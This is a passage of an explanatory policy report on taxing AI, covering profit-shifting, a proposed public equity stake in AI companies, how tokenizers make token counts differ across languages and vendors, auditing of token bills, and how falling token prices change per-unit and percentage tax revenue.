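ITEP's rates cover only profits that companies report in the United States, and AI companies may be able to report them elsewhere. Suppose a company sells tokens for $100 that cost $60 to produce. It has moved the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and it pays the subsidiary a $30 royalty. Its US profit drops from $40 to $10, and its 21% tax drops from $8.40 to $2.10. The United States taxes some profits of foreign subsidiaries at a lower rate, which recovers part of the difference. A 3% sales tax on the tokens would raise $3 whether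 or not the company paid the royalty.

A trained model is well suited to shifting profits into tax havens because it is easy to transfer and nobody outside the company knows what it is worth. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to use tax havens as older technology companies have, and they point to bills by Sanders and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that would tax offshore profits more heavily when foreign governments don't. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, also think taxes on AI itself are a poor fit, and would focus on digital companies' rents and on cross-border problems.

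### Taking shares instead of cash

Sanders would take part of the company, which avoids the problem of measuring its profit. In June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give a public fund 50% of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, and someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

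According to TaxProf Blog, the idea came from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose article on it Sanders had seen. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) calls a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. AI companies have also shown interest in public funds. The bill quotes OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a similar idea from Anthropic, though neither quotation mentions giving up half the company.

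The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs. A company with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares, so companies near the threshold would have a strong incentive to stay below it. Some companies would first have to split off their AI business. For Google, this would presumably require deciding how much of its search engine counts as AI.

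Wamhoff and colleagues describe the tax as a one-time levy, but the bill also taxes shares that a company issues later. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first tax, with the fund and private shareholders owning $100 billion each. It sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data center worth $20 billion, and has to give the fund as many shares as it sells. The company is now worth $220 billion. The fund owns half, or $110 billion, and the new investors own $20 billion. That leaves the old private shareholders with $90 billion, a loss of $10 billion on a project that should have broken even. To avoid a loss, they would need the data center to be worth $40 billion, twice its cost. The rule stops companies from diluting the fund's stake, but it would make raising money very expensive for an AI company that doesn't yet have profits to invest.

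Getting cash out of the fund would also be difficult. Wamhoff and colleagues report an estimate that it would start with about $7 trillion. The U.S. Senate bill sets yearly payouts at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every American. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares. To cover $350 billion from dividends on half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, well above the combined 2025 US profits of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If dividends fell short, either the fund would have to sell shares by choice or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

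The fund would get votes as well as money. A seven-member commission would choose as many directors as the fund's shares allowed, and the directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. They might vote against selling a product that would put many people out of work. That could do more for those workers than a 3% tax, but it would make the fund's shares worth less.

Congress has never used a tax to take part ownership of a company, so nobody knows whether the courts would allow it. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The case is good support for collecting a tax in something other than money. It is weaker support for taking half of a company, which would also give the government a vote on how the company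 is run.

### Leaving the tax code mostly alone

Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that he doesn't expect AI to displace so many workers so quickly that the country can't handle it. He also sees no reason why a new way of earning income should make taxing income and consumption a mistake.

Muresianu supports only changes that he thinks make sense whatever happens with AI. Besides his move toward taxing consumption, these include reforms to unemployment insurance and to the tax treatment of worker training. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* recommends a broader income tax, corporate tax reform or a consumption tax if Congress wants to pay for new programs. Leddy quotes Lautz and colleagues, also of the Tax Foundation, as saying that taxing profits captures AI's gains better than taking away fast deductions for data centers. Both they and ITEP want to tax profits,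 but ITEP considers those deductions a large part of what is wrong with the profit tax.

The Cato Institute (2026) goes further and rejects the premise that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor. If that is right, a shift of income from workers to owners threatens revenue much less.

The last of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios is the strongest challenge to people who would leave the tax code alone. Existing taxes keep the debt below CBO's forecast, but the second half-point of extra growth does not reduce the debt any further, because the income goes to owners who pay a lower rate. Holtz-Eakin would answer that such a large shift in income is unlikely. If he is wrong, Congress could raise the rates on capital when the shift appeared in the data, without inventing a new tax.

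## Can tokens be defined and counted the same way everywhere?

A token tax, unlike a profit tax, needs a definition of a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can write one. He told Bloomberg Government that things in the digital world can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged infinite number of ways." Each AI company can count its own tokens exactly, but companies split text by different rules, and a company can change its rules when it releases a new model.

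### How engineers build a tokenizer

Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. Engineers take a large sample of text and break it into single characters, or into the bytes that computers use to store them. A program finds the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often, joins them into a new token, and repeats the search. If the whole sample were the words "banana" and "bandana", the program would first join "a" and "n" into "an", which occurs four times.

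| Round | New token | "banana" | "bandana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | b, a, n, a, n, a | b, a, n, d, a, n, a |
| 1 | an | b, an, an, a | b, an, d, an, a |
| 2 | ban | ban, an, a | ban, d, an, a |
| 3 | ana | ban, ana | ban, d, ana |

The program joins "a" and "n" first because they occur together four times. (The next two joins tie, so their order is arbitrary.) After three rounds, 13 letters have become five tokens. The finished tokenizer applies the same joins, in the same order, to any text a customer sends. It splits "cabana", which wasn't in the sample, into "c", "a", "ban" and "a". That is twice as many tokens as "banana" gets, although both words have six letters.

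A real tokenizer goes through many thousands of rounds. GPT-4's has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and GPT-4o's has 200,019, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). A tokenizer splits text that resembles the sample into fewer, longer tokens than other text.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained several tokenizers on the same amount of text from the European Parliament, varying only the share of French. With no French in the sample, a French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, it needed only 1.17 times as many. Raising the share to 75% cut French counts by just another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. No sample is neutral, because engineers have to choose its mix of languages, and that choice affects how many tokens each language needs.

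### The same text on seven tokenizers

Serval also ran 1,997 sentences of English news through seven current tokenizers. Six produced between about 52,000 and 54,000 tokens. The tokenizer that Anthropic uses for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 produced 84,000. Under a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, a customer who sent the news to one of those Claude models would therefore pay about 60% more tax than one who sent it to a model with OpenAI's tokenizer.

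The gaps are wider in other languages. The table shows how many tokens the same news takes in four languages for every token it takes in English.

| Company (tokenizer) | French | Chinese | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o200k) | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Meta (Llama 3) | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
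| Google (Gemma 3) | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral (Tekken) | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Anthropic (Claude 5) | 1.45 | 1.15 | not measured | not measured |

These differences have shrunk for some languages. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English, as Serval recounts. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports that Marathi, a language of western India, took 5.04 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer but 1.82 times as many with GPT-4o's. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, still takes 14 times as many tokens as English with Mistral's tokenizer.

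A percentage tax doesn't solve this problem. If a French text takes 45% more tokens than an English one on the same model, at the same price per token, it also costs 45% more, so a per-token tax and a percentage tax both rise by 45%. The percentage tax is better only when customers compare sellers, because sellers whose tokens each cover less text can charge less per token.

Irwin and colleagues would set separate tax rates for different languages. This would require identifying the language of every request, and many requests contain more than one. If an Indian shop sent a model its returns policy in English and a complaint in Hindi, it would be unclear which rate applied. Many Indians also write in Hinglish, a mixture of the two. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hinglish takes 1.28 times as many tokens as English, and Hindi takes 1.57 times as many.

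### When a company changes its tokenizer

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same list price as Opus 4.6, but a different tokenizer. The company said the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text and could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same input. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran one long prompt through both and got 5,039 tokens from the old tokenizer and 7,335 from the new one, an increase of 46%. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports an average increase of 37% across 483 samples that users submitted.

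Bills rose by less than that. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts, for customers who switched from one version to the other on OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 from the same text, at the same regular price. Willison treats that as a price increase.

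At that regular price, either kind of token tax would raise about 30% more from each text than it would with Sonnet 4.6, because the customer pays about 30% more. The two taxes have different effects when a seller adjusts its price to match its token size. Suppose one vendor's tokenizer splits a text into 1,000 tokens, and the vendor charges $5 per million tokens. Another vendor's tokenizer splits the same text into 1,350 tokens, and that vendor charges $3.70 per million. The table shows what a customer would pay to process a million such texts.

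| | Larger tokens | Smaller tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each text | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $3.70 |
| Bill before tax | $5,000 | $4,995 |
| Tax of 50 cents per million tokens | $500 | $675 |
| Tax of 3% | $150 | $150 |

Both customers pay the same bill, but the one whose vendor uses smaller tokens pays 35% more in per-unit tax. The economist David Friedman made this objection to Mark Cuban's proposal, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). He argued that the tax would discriminate between AI companies for reasons unrelated to any harm they do. His claim that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English is out of date, since Chinese took between 5% fewer and 40% more in Serval's test. But the objection holds, and Claude's count for English is better evidence for it.

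The vendor with smaller tokens could save its customer $175 by adopting a tokenizer like its competitor's. It could save more by giving whole phrases such as "as soon as possible" a single token, and Serval mentions two recent methods that let tokens cross word boundaries. Vendors of the cheapest models have the most to gain. If a million output tokens cost 25 cents, a 50-cent tax on them is 200% of the price. If each token held twice as much text and cost twice as much, the tax would fall to 100% of the price.

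Switching tokenizers to reduce the tax also has drawbacks for the company. Serval's prototype tokenizer needs 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French but about 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German, and a company that switched to it would have to retrain at least part of its model. Few companies would retrain an existing model to save a small tax, but they might well change the tokenizer for their next model, which they have to train anyway.

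Irwin and colleagues aren't worried about differences between tokenizers, because they think a token tax would encourage companies to split text more efficiently and so save energy. This is plausible, since a model does a similar amount of arithmetic for each token. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so a company that doubled the size of its tokens and charged twice as much for each would owe the same tax. A fixed tax per token would provide the incentive, but a company could also lower that tax by changing only its billing, for instance by calling each bundle of ten tokens one token, so the law would have to forbid this.

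### Which tokens to count

Even on a single model, "the number of tokens" can mean several things. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking AI bills, counts five kinds: new input, input read from the cache, input written to the cache, reasoning, and output. Some tokens fall into more than one category, so each price list has to specify how to charge for the overlap, and a tax law would have to do the same.

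The choice of which tokens to count would greatly change the tax on the shop that uses a model to answer its 20,000 complaints a year. Each complaint takes 25,000 tokens, of which 15,000 are the cached returns policy, 5,000 are other input, and 5,000 are output. Only 500 of the output tokens appear in the reply. At 50 cents per million tokens, the shop's annual tax would be $250 if the law counted everything, $100 if it left out cached input, $50 if it counted only output, and $5 if it counted only the visible reply.

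Conversations also inflate the count because, as Serval notes, software commonly resends the full history to the model at each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has received 55,000 tokens of input after ten turns, although the conversation is only 10,000 tokens long. A tax on every input token would tax the first turn ten times. One argument for this is that the seller has to process the text each time, but caching makes the repeats much cheaper.

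Token counts for images and sound are harder to compare than those for text. A model typically processes a picture by cutting it into small patches, and each company has its own rule for how many tokens a picture of a given size uses. The count can depend on the resolution as much as on what the picture shows. Two companies can therefore correctly report very different counts for the same photograph.

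Some models don't use ordinary tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) describes ByT5, which reads raw bytes, and CANINE, which reads single characters. These designs remove the differences caused by a tokenizer's vocabulary, but they require the model to process much longer sequences. A thousand ordinary tokens of English are about 4,000 bytes, so a tax that counted each byte as a token would quadruple. Researchers have also experimented with models that do some of their reasoning in internal numbers, without producing text. If the shop's model worked like that, its 4,500 reasoning tokens could disappear from the count while its computer did just as much work. A per-unit tax would encourage this, leaving people with less reasoning to read when they wanted to know why a model had done something.

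### Checking the seller's count

Customers mostly have to trust the seller's token counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model. It shows 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could see only 11% of the output on the bill. The finance director of Priceline's IT department told The Next Web that he was already finding discrepancies between the usage vendors reported and the company's own data, though the discrepancies alone don't show whose figures were wrong.

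Even visible text doesn't have a single correct count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could claim the model had produced "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four. The customer would see the same word. In the paper's tests on small open-weight models, a dishonest seller could overcharge by up to 11.2% while reporting only splits the model might plausibly have produced. With stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the figure fell to 1.8% or less.

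They prove that if a price is the sum of a charge for each token, the charge must depend on the characters in the text for a seller to have no reason to lie about how the text was split into tokens. The simplest such scheme is a fixed price per character. A government could likewise tax characters, which anyone can count in text they can see. But a seller could still make its models wordier, and a customer still couldn't count the characters in hidden reasoning. A character tax wouldn't treat languages equally either. The French version of Serval's news text has 18% more characters than the English one, a smaller gap than in tokens. Chinese text would be taxed far less than English because Chinese often needs only one or two characters for a word.

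A later paper, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), proposes a test for false splits. An auditor sends the seller a series of prompts and compares the reported token count of each answer with the average number of tokens the model would use for the same text. One high count proves little, but the evidence builds if the counts keep coming out too high. The test caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. The auditor needs to know the probability the model gives to each possible next token. This is easy to find for an open-weight model, but the makers of proprietary models would have to disclose it.

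This test checks for overcounting, but a tax office would worry about undercounting. A seller can't undercount visible text as much as it can overcount it, because a tokenizer's normal split is usually close to the shortest one available. It could undercount hidden reasoning by much more.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to audit hidden reasoning without publishing it. The seller turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and gives the auditor a short code that depends on all the fingerprints. The auditor then requests a random sample, checks it against the code, and uses small neural networks to judge whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the answer. The system detected up to 94.7% of cases when sellers added three fake tokens for every real one, but only about 40% when 10% of the tokens were fake. It also needs the seller's cooperation and sometimes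 rejects honest reasoning, which can stray far from the final answer.

Wang and colleagues avoid the fingerprints by training a small model to estimate the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer. They count an estimate as correct if it is within 33% of the true length. One version was correct for 88% of general questions, but only 64% of math problems and about 60% of medical and coding ones. For a tax on a company's annual total, the error in the total matters more, and errors on individual requests partly cancel out. That version's error in the total ranged from about 5% to 17%, depending on the subject. That might be good enough to decide which companies to investigate, but not to calculate what they owe.

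These estimates also depend on sample data from the seller. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three auditing methods and found that none works against a dishonest seller, because each relies on evidence the seller supplies.

The system Du and colleagues published in November requires less trust in the seller. The customer, the software that makes the requests, any company that passes them on, and the AI company sign a record of each handoff. An auditor matches these records to the bill one by one. The seller also has to prove its count, either by running the model on secure hardware that certifies what it did or by supplying a cryptographic proof. In the researchers' tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent requests, and the basic version with signed receipts hardly slowed the models down.

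This method should make it much harder to overcharge customers. It may be less useful for collecting tax, since it works best when the companies don't trust one another and keep their own records. A buyer and seller who both save money by leaving a request out of their records have little reason to expose each other. A cheaper safeguard is to make sellers use the same count for the tax return as for the bill, so that a seller who hides a million tokens from the tax office also can't charge for them. But this wouldn't work for subscriptions or free use, where the bill doesn't depend on the count.

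### A three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to do most of the checking. If an AI company rents computers from Amazon, for example, Amazon would verify the company's token count and report the tax it owed. The audit would have up to three stages, each more intrusive or less exact than an ordinary meter reading.

In the first, the cloud company would compare the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs. Cloud companies would have to start logging tokens as well as computing use, without exposing what users wrote. Irwin and colleagues say the same requirements would apply to a company that fills both roles, but the check would be much less independent. Google, for example, would in effect be auditing itself when it runs its own models in its own data centers.

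If the count couldn't be verified, the cloud company would switch to a standard charge, the proposed "norm tax." An independent commission would track how many tokens each type of model uses in an average request, and a company that reported suspiciously few would pay as if it had used the average. For example, if the average for a model is 10,000 tokens per request and a company reports 2,000, it would owe $5,000 on a million requests instead of $1,000, at a rate of 50 cents per million tokens.

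Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, which sets official prices for oil because an oil company could otherwise lower its taxable profit by selling cheaply to its own subsidiary. But Norway can still measure how many barrels the company produced. Irwin and colleagues would use the average in place of the actual number of tokens, which varies enormously from one request to the next. An honest company could be taxed on tokens it never produced if its customers ask short questions, and a company that wanted to cheat could report just enough tokens to avoid suspicion.

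The last stage is a full inspection, in which the AI company shows outside auditors how its model produced the tokens. Irwin and colleagues would rather keep this as a last resort because companies want to protect their trade secrets, but they admit that the first two stages are unsolved problems and that full inspections would be necessary for now. The European Union's AI Act offers some precedent. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that it lets authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems when other ways of checking them have failed.

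For ordinary sales, a percentage tax needs very little of this, because the tax office can check a company's receipts against its customers' invoices.

### Who is writing a standard

A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whichever company sells it. No country seems to have a legal standard like that for tokens, and H.R. 10044's "discrete units of data" isn't precise enough to serve as one.

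Industry has started work on a standard, mainly because companies have trouble understanding their own AI bills. In August the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, launched a Tokenomics Foundation with 30 initial members, including JPMorganChase, Accenture, IBM and Oracle. The new foundation plans to publish definitions of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. Its founding members don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies whose token counts most need to be comparable.

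The new group will also help extend FOCUS, a common format for cloud bills, to cover tokens. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) explains that existing billing systems weren't designed for tokens. A common format would help a tax office because every seller would report cached input in the same column. But Claude tokens and GPT tokens would still represent different amounts of text.

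*Verifiable Usage Accounting for IoA* (2026), a draft technical standard, covers AI agents that belong to different companies and give each other work. It defines common records of what each agent used and ways to correct and dispute them, but it leaves prices to the companies. Records like these could help a government avoid taxing the same tokens twice as they pass from one company to another.

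The Tokenomics Foundation itself wants to measure AI costs per call rather than per token, because a call corresponds more closely to a piece of work. Estrada (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and others are teaming up on a new venture*, writes that many companies are trying to connect their token use to business value instead of just counting tokens. The standard that emerges may therefore be better for managing a budget than for collecting a per-unit tax.

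### Pricing tokens that nobody buys

A percentage tax needs a price, but AI companies give away a lot of tokens. H.R. 10044 deals with this by using fair market value, which normally means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, that could be $20, $40 or $120, depending on which of OpenAI's speeds is the right comparison. The bill's 2% tax would then be 40 cents, 80 cents or $2.40. OpenAI could also argue that most free users wouldn't pay any of those prices.

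A more reliable method is to value free tokens at the average price the company actually receives for paid ones. Suppose it sells 800 trillion tokens from a model for $1.6 billion, or $2 per million, and gives away another 200 trillion. The free tokens are then worth $400 million. The great advantage of this method is that the size of a token doesn't matter. If the company doubled the size, it would sell 400 trillion tokens at $4 per million and give away 100 trillion, still worth $400 million. The tax office would need separate averages for input, cached input and output, since free users may use a different mix of these than paying customers.

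That doesn't help with a search company that uses its own model only to write free answers, because it has no token sales to average. The tax office could use another company's price, but then the differences between tokenizers matter again. Suppose the search company's tokenizer splits a text into 1,350 tokens, while the other company's splits it into 1,000 and that company charges $5 per million tokens. The tax office would value the text at 0.675 cents instead of 0.5 cents, which is 35% too much.

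It could instead add a normal profit to what the tokens cost to produce, as Senator Wyden's staff propose for data centers. Laurent Gil, the president of the software company Cast AI, says in the Linux Foundation's announcement that almost no businesses know that cost. According to his company's research, businesses use only 5% of their AI chips' capacity, so most of a token's cost comes from idle hardware. A company that used 50% of the same chips' capacity would produce ten times as many tokens for roughly the same cost, apart from electricity. Under this method, each of the more wasteful company's tokens would have a much higher taxable value.

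Norway's system of official oil prices suits this problem better than the one Irwin and colleagues want to use it for. A government could publish an official price for each class of model, based on real sales, and adjust it for the size of each company's tokens. The adjustment would be fairly easy for text. Claude's tokenizer is secret, but Serval measured it with 7,991 free requests to Anthropic's counting service. Deciding which models belong in the same class would be harder, since one may need ten times as much reasoning as another to answer the same question. Norway also only has to price crude oil, while AI companies release new models every few months, so their official prices would need constant revision.

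## What falling prices do to the tax

Official prices for AI models would need constant revision partly because actual prices change so fast. Actual prices mostly fell in the second half of 2026. A percentage tax adjusts automatically, but a per-unit tax of 50 cents per million tokens becomes larger relative to the price whenever tokens get cheaper. How quickly that happens depends on which price one measures.

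### Which prices are falling

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. For each of six tests, it found the cheapest model that could match a given score and tracked that lowest price over time. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024 the small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score for 12 cents per million. Across all the tests and scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they produce so many more tokens that a price per token would be misleading. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

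By contrast, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found no clear trend in the list prices of top-tier models from 2020 to early 2026. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, though the fitted curves match the data only loosely. Du defines the top tier as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price fell below that would drop out of the tier.

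Still, OpenAI's prices in 2026 fit the pattern. In June, its GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as the model it replaced, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). By November the flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. The shop's complaint, which costs 24.6 cents with Astra, would have cost about 18 cents with Sol for the same number of tokens. But OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% five weeks after announcing the model.

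How much people spend on AI depends on whether they keep using it for the same tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's findings. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods mainly help models make good use of longer outputs, which would keep costs high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the cost of any given ability still falls fast.

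But people have started giving models much bigger tasks. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) distinguishes accounts that behave like a person chatting from those that behave like an agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps. In October, the average request contained 86,200 tokens for an agent and about 3,500 for a person. At November prices, the agent's request costs about a cent and the person's about a seventh of a cent. Agent conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for a person. If each turn is one request, the agent's conversation costs about $1.16 and the person's less than a cent.

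The most useful figure for a tax is the average price customers actually pay per token. The table shows four measures of it for 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) is the source for the figures from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, and Silicon Data, which publishes AI price indexes. The rest come from OpenRouter.

| Average price per million tokens | Earlier in 2026 | Latest | Change |
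|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | $2.07 (late May) | About $0.95 (October) | −54% |
| Ramp, US businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 (late February) | About $0.63 (October) | −48% |
| OpenRouter, people | $0.82 (January) | $0.41 (November) | −50% |
| OpenRouter, agents | $1.00 (January) | $0.12 (November) | −88% |

Prices rose for part of the year. In late May, just as Silicon Data's index peaked, The AI Daily Brief wrote that token prices were rising and that companies were cutting back on experiments. Launches also raise the average temporarily. Ramp's figure for OpenAI jumped when Sol came out and then drifted back down, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

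Much of the fall in prices seems to come from changes in what customers buy, rather than from lower list prices. Overfeed's *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) reports that 83% of the paid models on OpenRouter kept the same price all month, while the others had 129 price cuts and 123 increases. Yet EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of paid tokens fell by 39% that month. Customers are switching to cheaper models, and agents reread a lot of cached text, which lowers the average because an output token on OpenRouter costs, on average, 28 times as much as a cached one.

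Token prices could rise again. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the cost of renting AI chips has gone up this year while token prices have gone down, and sellers can't absorb the higher cost forever. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers today's prices unstable because computing power is scarce.

### The 200-fold claim

Critics of a per-unit tax often cite a much faster decline. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman argues that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years running, so a fixed tax would soon become confiscatory. The number probably comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate of the decline rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year if it leaves out data from before January 2024.

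That leaves only about 13 months of data, not two years. The estimate also measures the lowest price of matching an older model's test score, so a customer who moves to a better model each year misses most of that saving. Two years of 200-fold annual declines would cut a $10 price to a fortieth of a cent. But what customers paid per token fell by about half in 2025, according to Bain analysts cited by Fortune (2026), and about sixfold on OpenRouter between early January and late November 2026.

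Friedman's conclusion doesn't depend on the 200-fold figure, though. If prices fall sixfold a year, a per-unit tax that starts at 5% of the price equals 30% of the price after one year and 180% after two. Even if prices only halve each year, the tax reaches 20% of the price after two years.

### Fifty cents on a shrinking price

A tax of 50 cents per million tokens is 5% of a $10 price, 50% of a $1 price and 500% of a 10-cent price. Roytburg reports that in early September, businesses on Ramp's platform were paying an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. A 50-cent tax would have been 56% of the Anthropic price and 104% of the OpenAI price.

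Steyer's "fraction of a cent" per token could mean a far higher rate. Even a thousandth of a cent is about ten times the average price per token in Silicon Data's index. Mallory McMorrow proposed a "modest fee" on companies' AI use while running for the Senate in Michigan, which The AI Daily Brief also describes as a fraction of a cent per token.

Let N be the number of tokens sold, in millions, and p the average price per million. If u is the per-unit tax per million tokens and r is the percentage tax rate, then

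per-unit revenue = u × N

percentage revenue = r × p × N.

The price appears only in the second formula. Since p × N is total spending on tokens, a percentage tax raises more money only if people spend more, no matter how many tokens they use.

Suppose companies sell a thousand trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for $10 billion. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens and a 5% tax on sales would each raise $500 million. Then the price falls to $1 per million. The table shows how much each tax would raise if the number of tokens sold grows threefold, tenfold or thirtyfold.

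| | Spending on tokens | Per-unit tax of 50 cents | Percentage tax of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Three times the tokens | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Ten times the tokens | $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Thirty times the tokens | $30 billion | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |

For most of 2026, the last of these cases was closest to reality. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. But the autumn looked more like the tenfold case. Ramp found that businesses' spending on tokens stayed flat in August and September although they used more tokens. In November, paid use grew 79% while spending grew only 8%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the most.

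A percentage tax raises less as token prices fall, which is a problem for anyone who wants revenue to grow as AI replaces workers. A 3% tax on the tokens that replaced the shop's clerk raises $148 a year. If the price falls tenfold, the tax raises less than $15, though the clerk is still out of work. A per-unit tax of 50 cents raises $250 at either price, but it rises from 5% of the shop's token bill to 51%.

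### How buyers would respond

The per-unit figures in the table are too high, because they assume that buyers ignore the tax. Suppose instead that sellers pass it on in full and that all the growth in tokens comes from lower prices. With the percentage tax, the price including tax falls from $10.50 to $1.05, which is tenfold. With the per-unit tax it falls from $10.50 to $1.50, which is only sevenfold. If a tenfold fall multiplies token use by g, and buyers respond in proportion throughout, a sevenfold fall multiplies it by about

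g^0.845.

In the thirtyfold case, token use grows only about 18-fold, and the per-unit tax raises $8.9 billion instead of $15 billion. In the tenfold case, it raises $3.5 billion instead of $5 billion. The true loss is probably smaller, since better models also lead people to use more tokens, whatever the price.

Irwin and colleagues discuss a related objection based on the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper. If cheap AI spreads through the economy in the same way, a tax could hold it back. Irwin and colleagues answer that the tax could start late, and that the risks of unemployment and inequality outweigh the benefit of lower prices. This defends their percentage tax better than it defends a per-unit tax, because a buyer who bears the whole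 per-unit tax always pays at least 50 cents per million tokens, however cheap tokens become.

Agents would bear the largest percentage increase. On OpenRouter's November figures, a 50-cent tax would raise the average price of an agent's tokens from 12 cents to 62 cents, about five times as much, and the price of a person's from 41 cents to 91 cents. Someone who wants to slow the replacement of workers might welcome that, because companies use agents to take over whole jobs. But agents' tokens are cheap mostly because many of them are cached text, which takes little computing to reread. The AI Daily Brief also raises concerns about companies that are still experimenting with AI, especially small ones, which can't negotiate discounts or spread the cost over large revenues.

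Brian Slesinsky earlier suggested a small tax on each call to a language model, partly to discourage people from running models in a loop, as agents do. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* replies that people would make fewer but longer, more elaborate calls. It also questions why the tax should be fixed, rather than a percentage of profits or revenue, when the cost of a call varies so much. A tax per token would remove the incentive to make longer calls, but it would still be a fixed charge on something whose cost varies.

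### Mark Cuban's $10 billion

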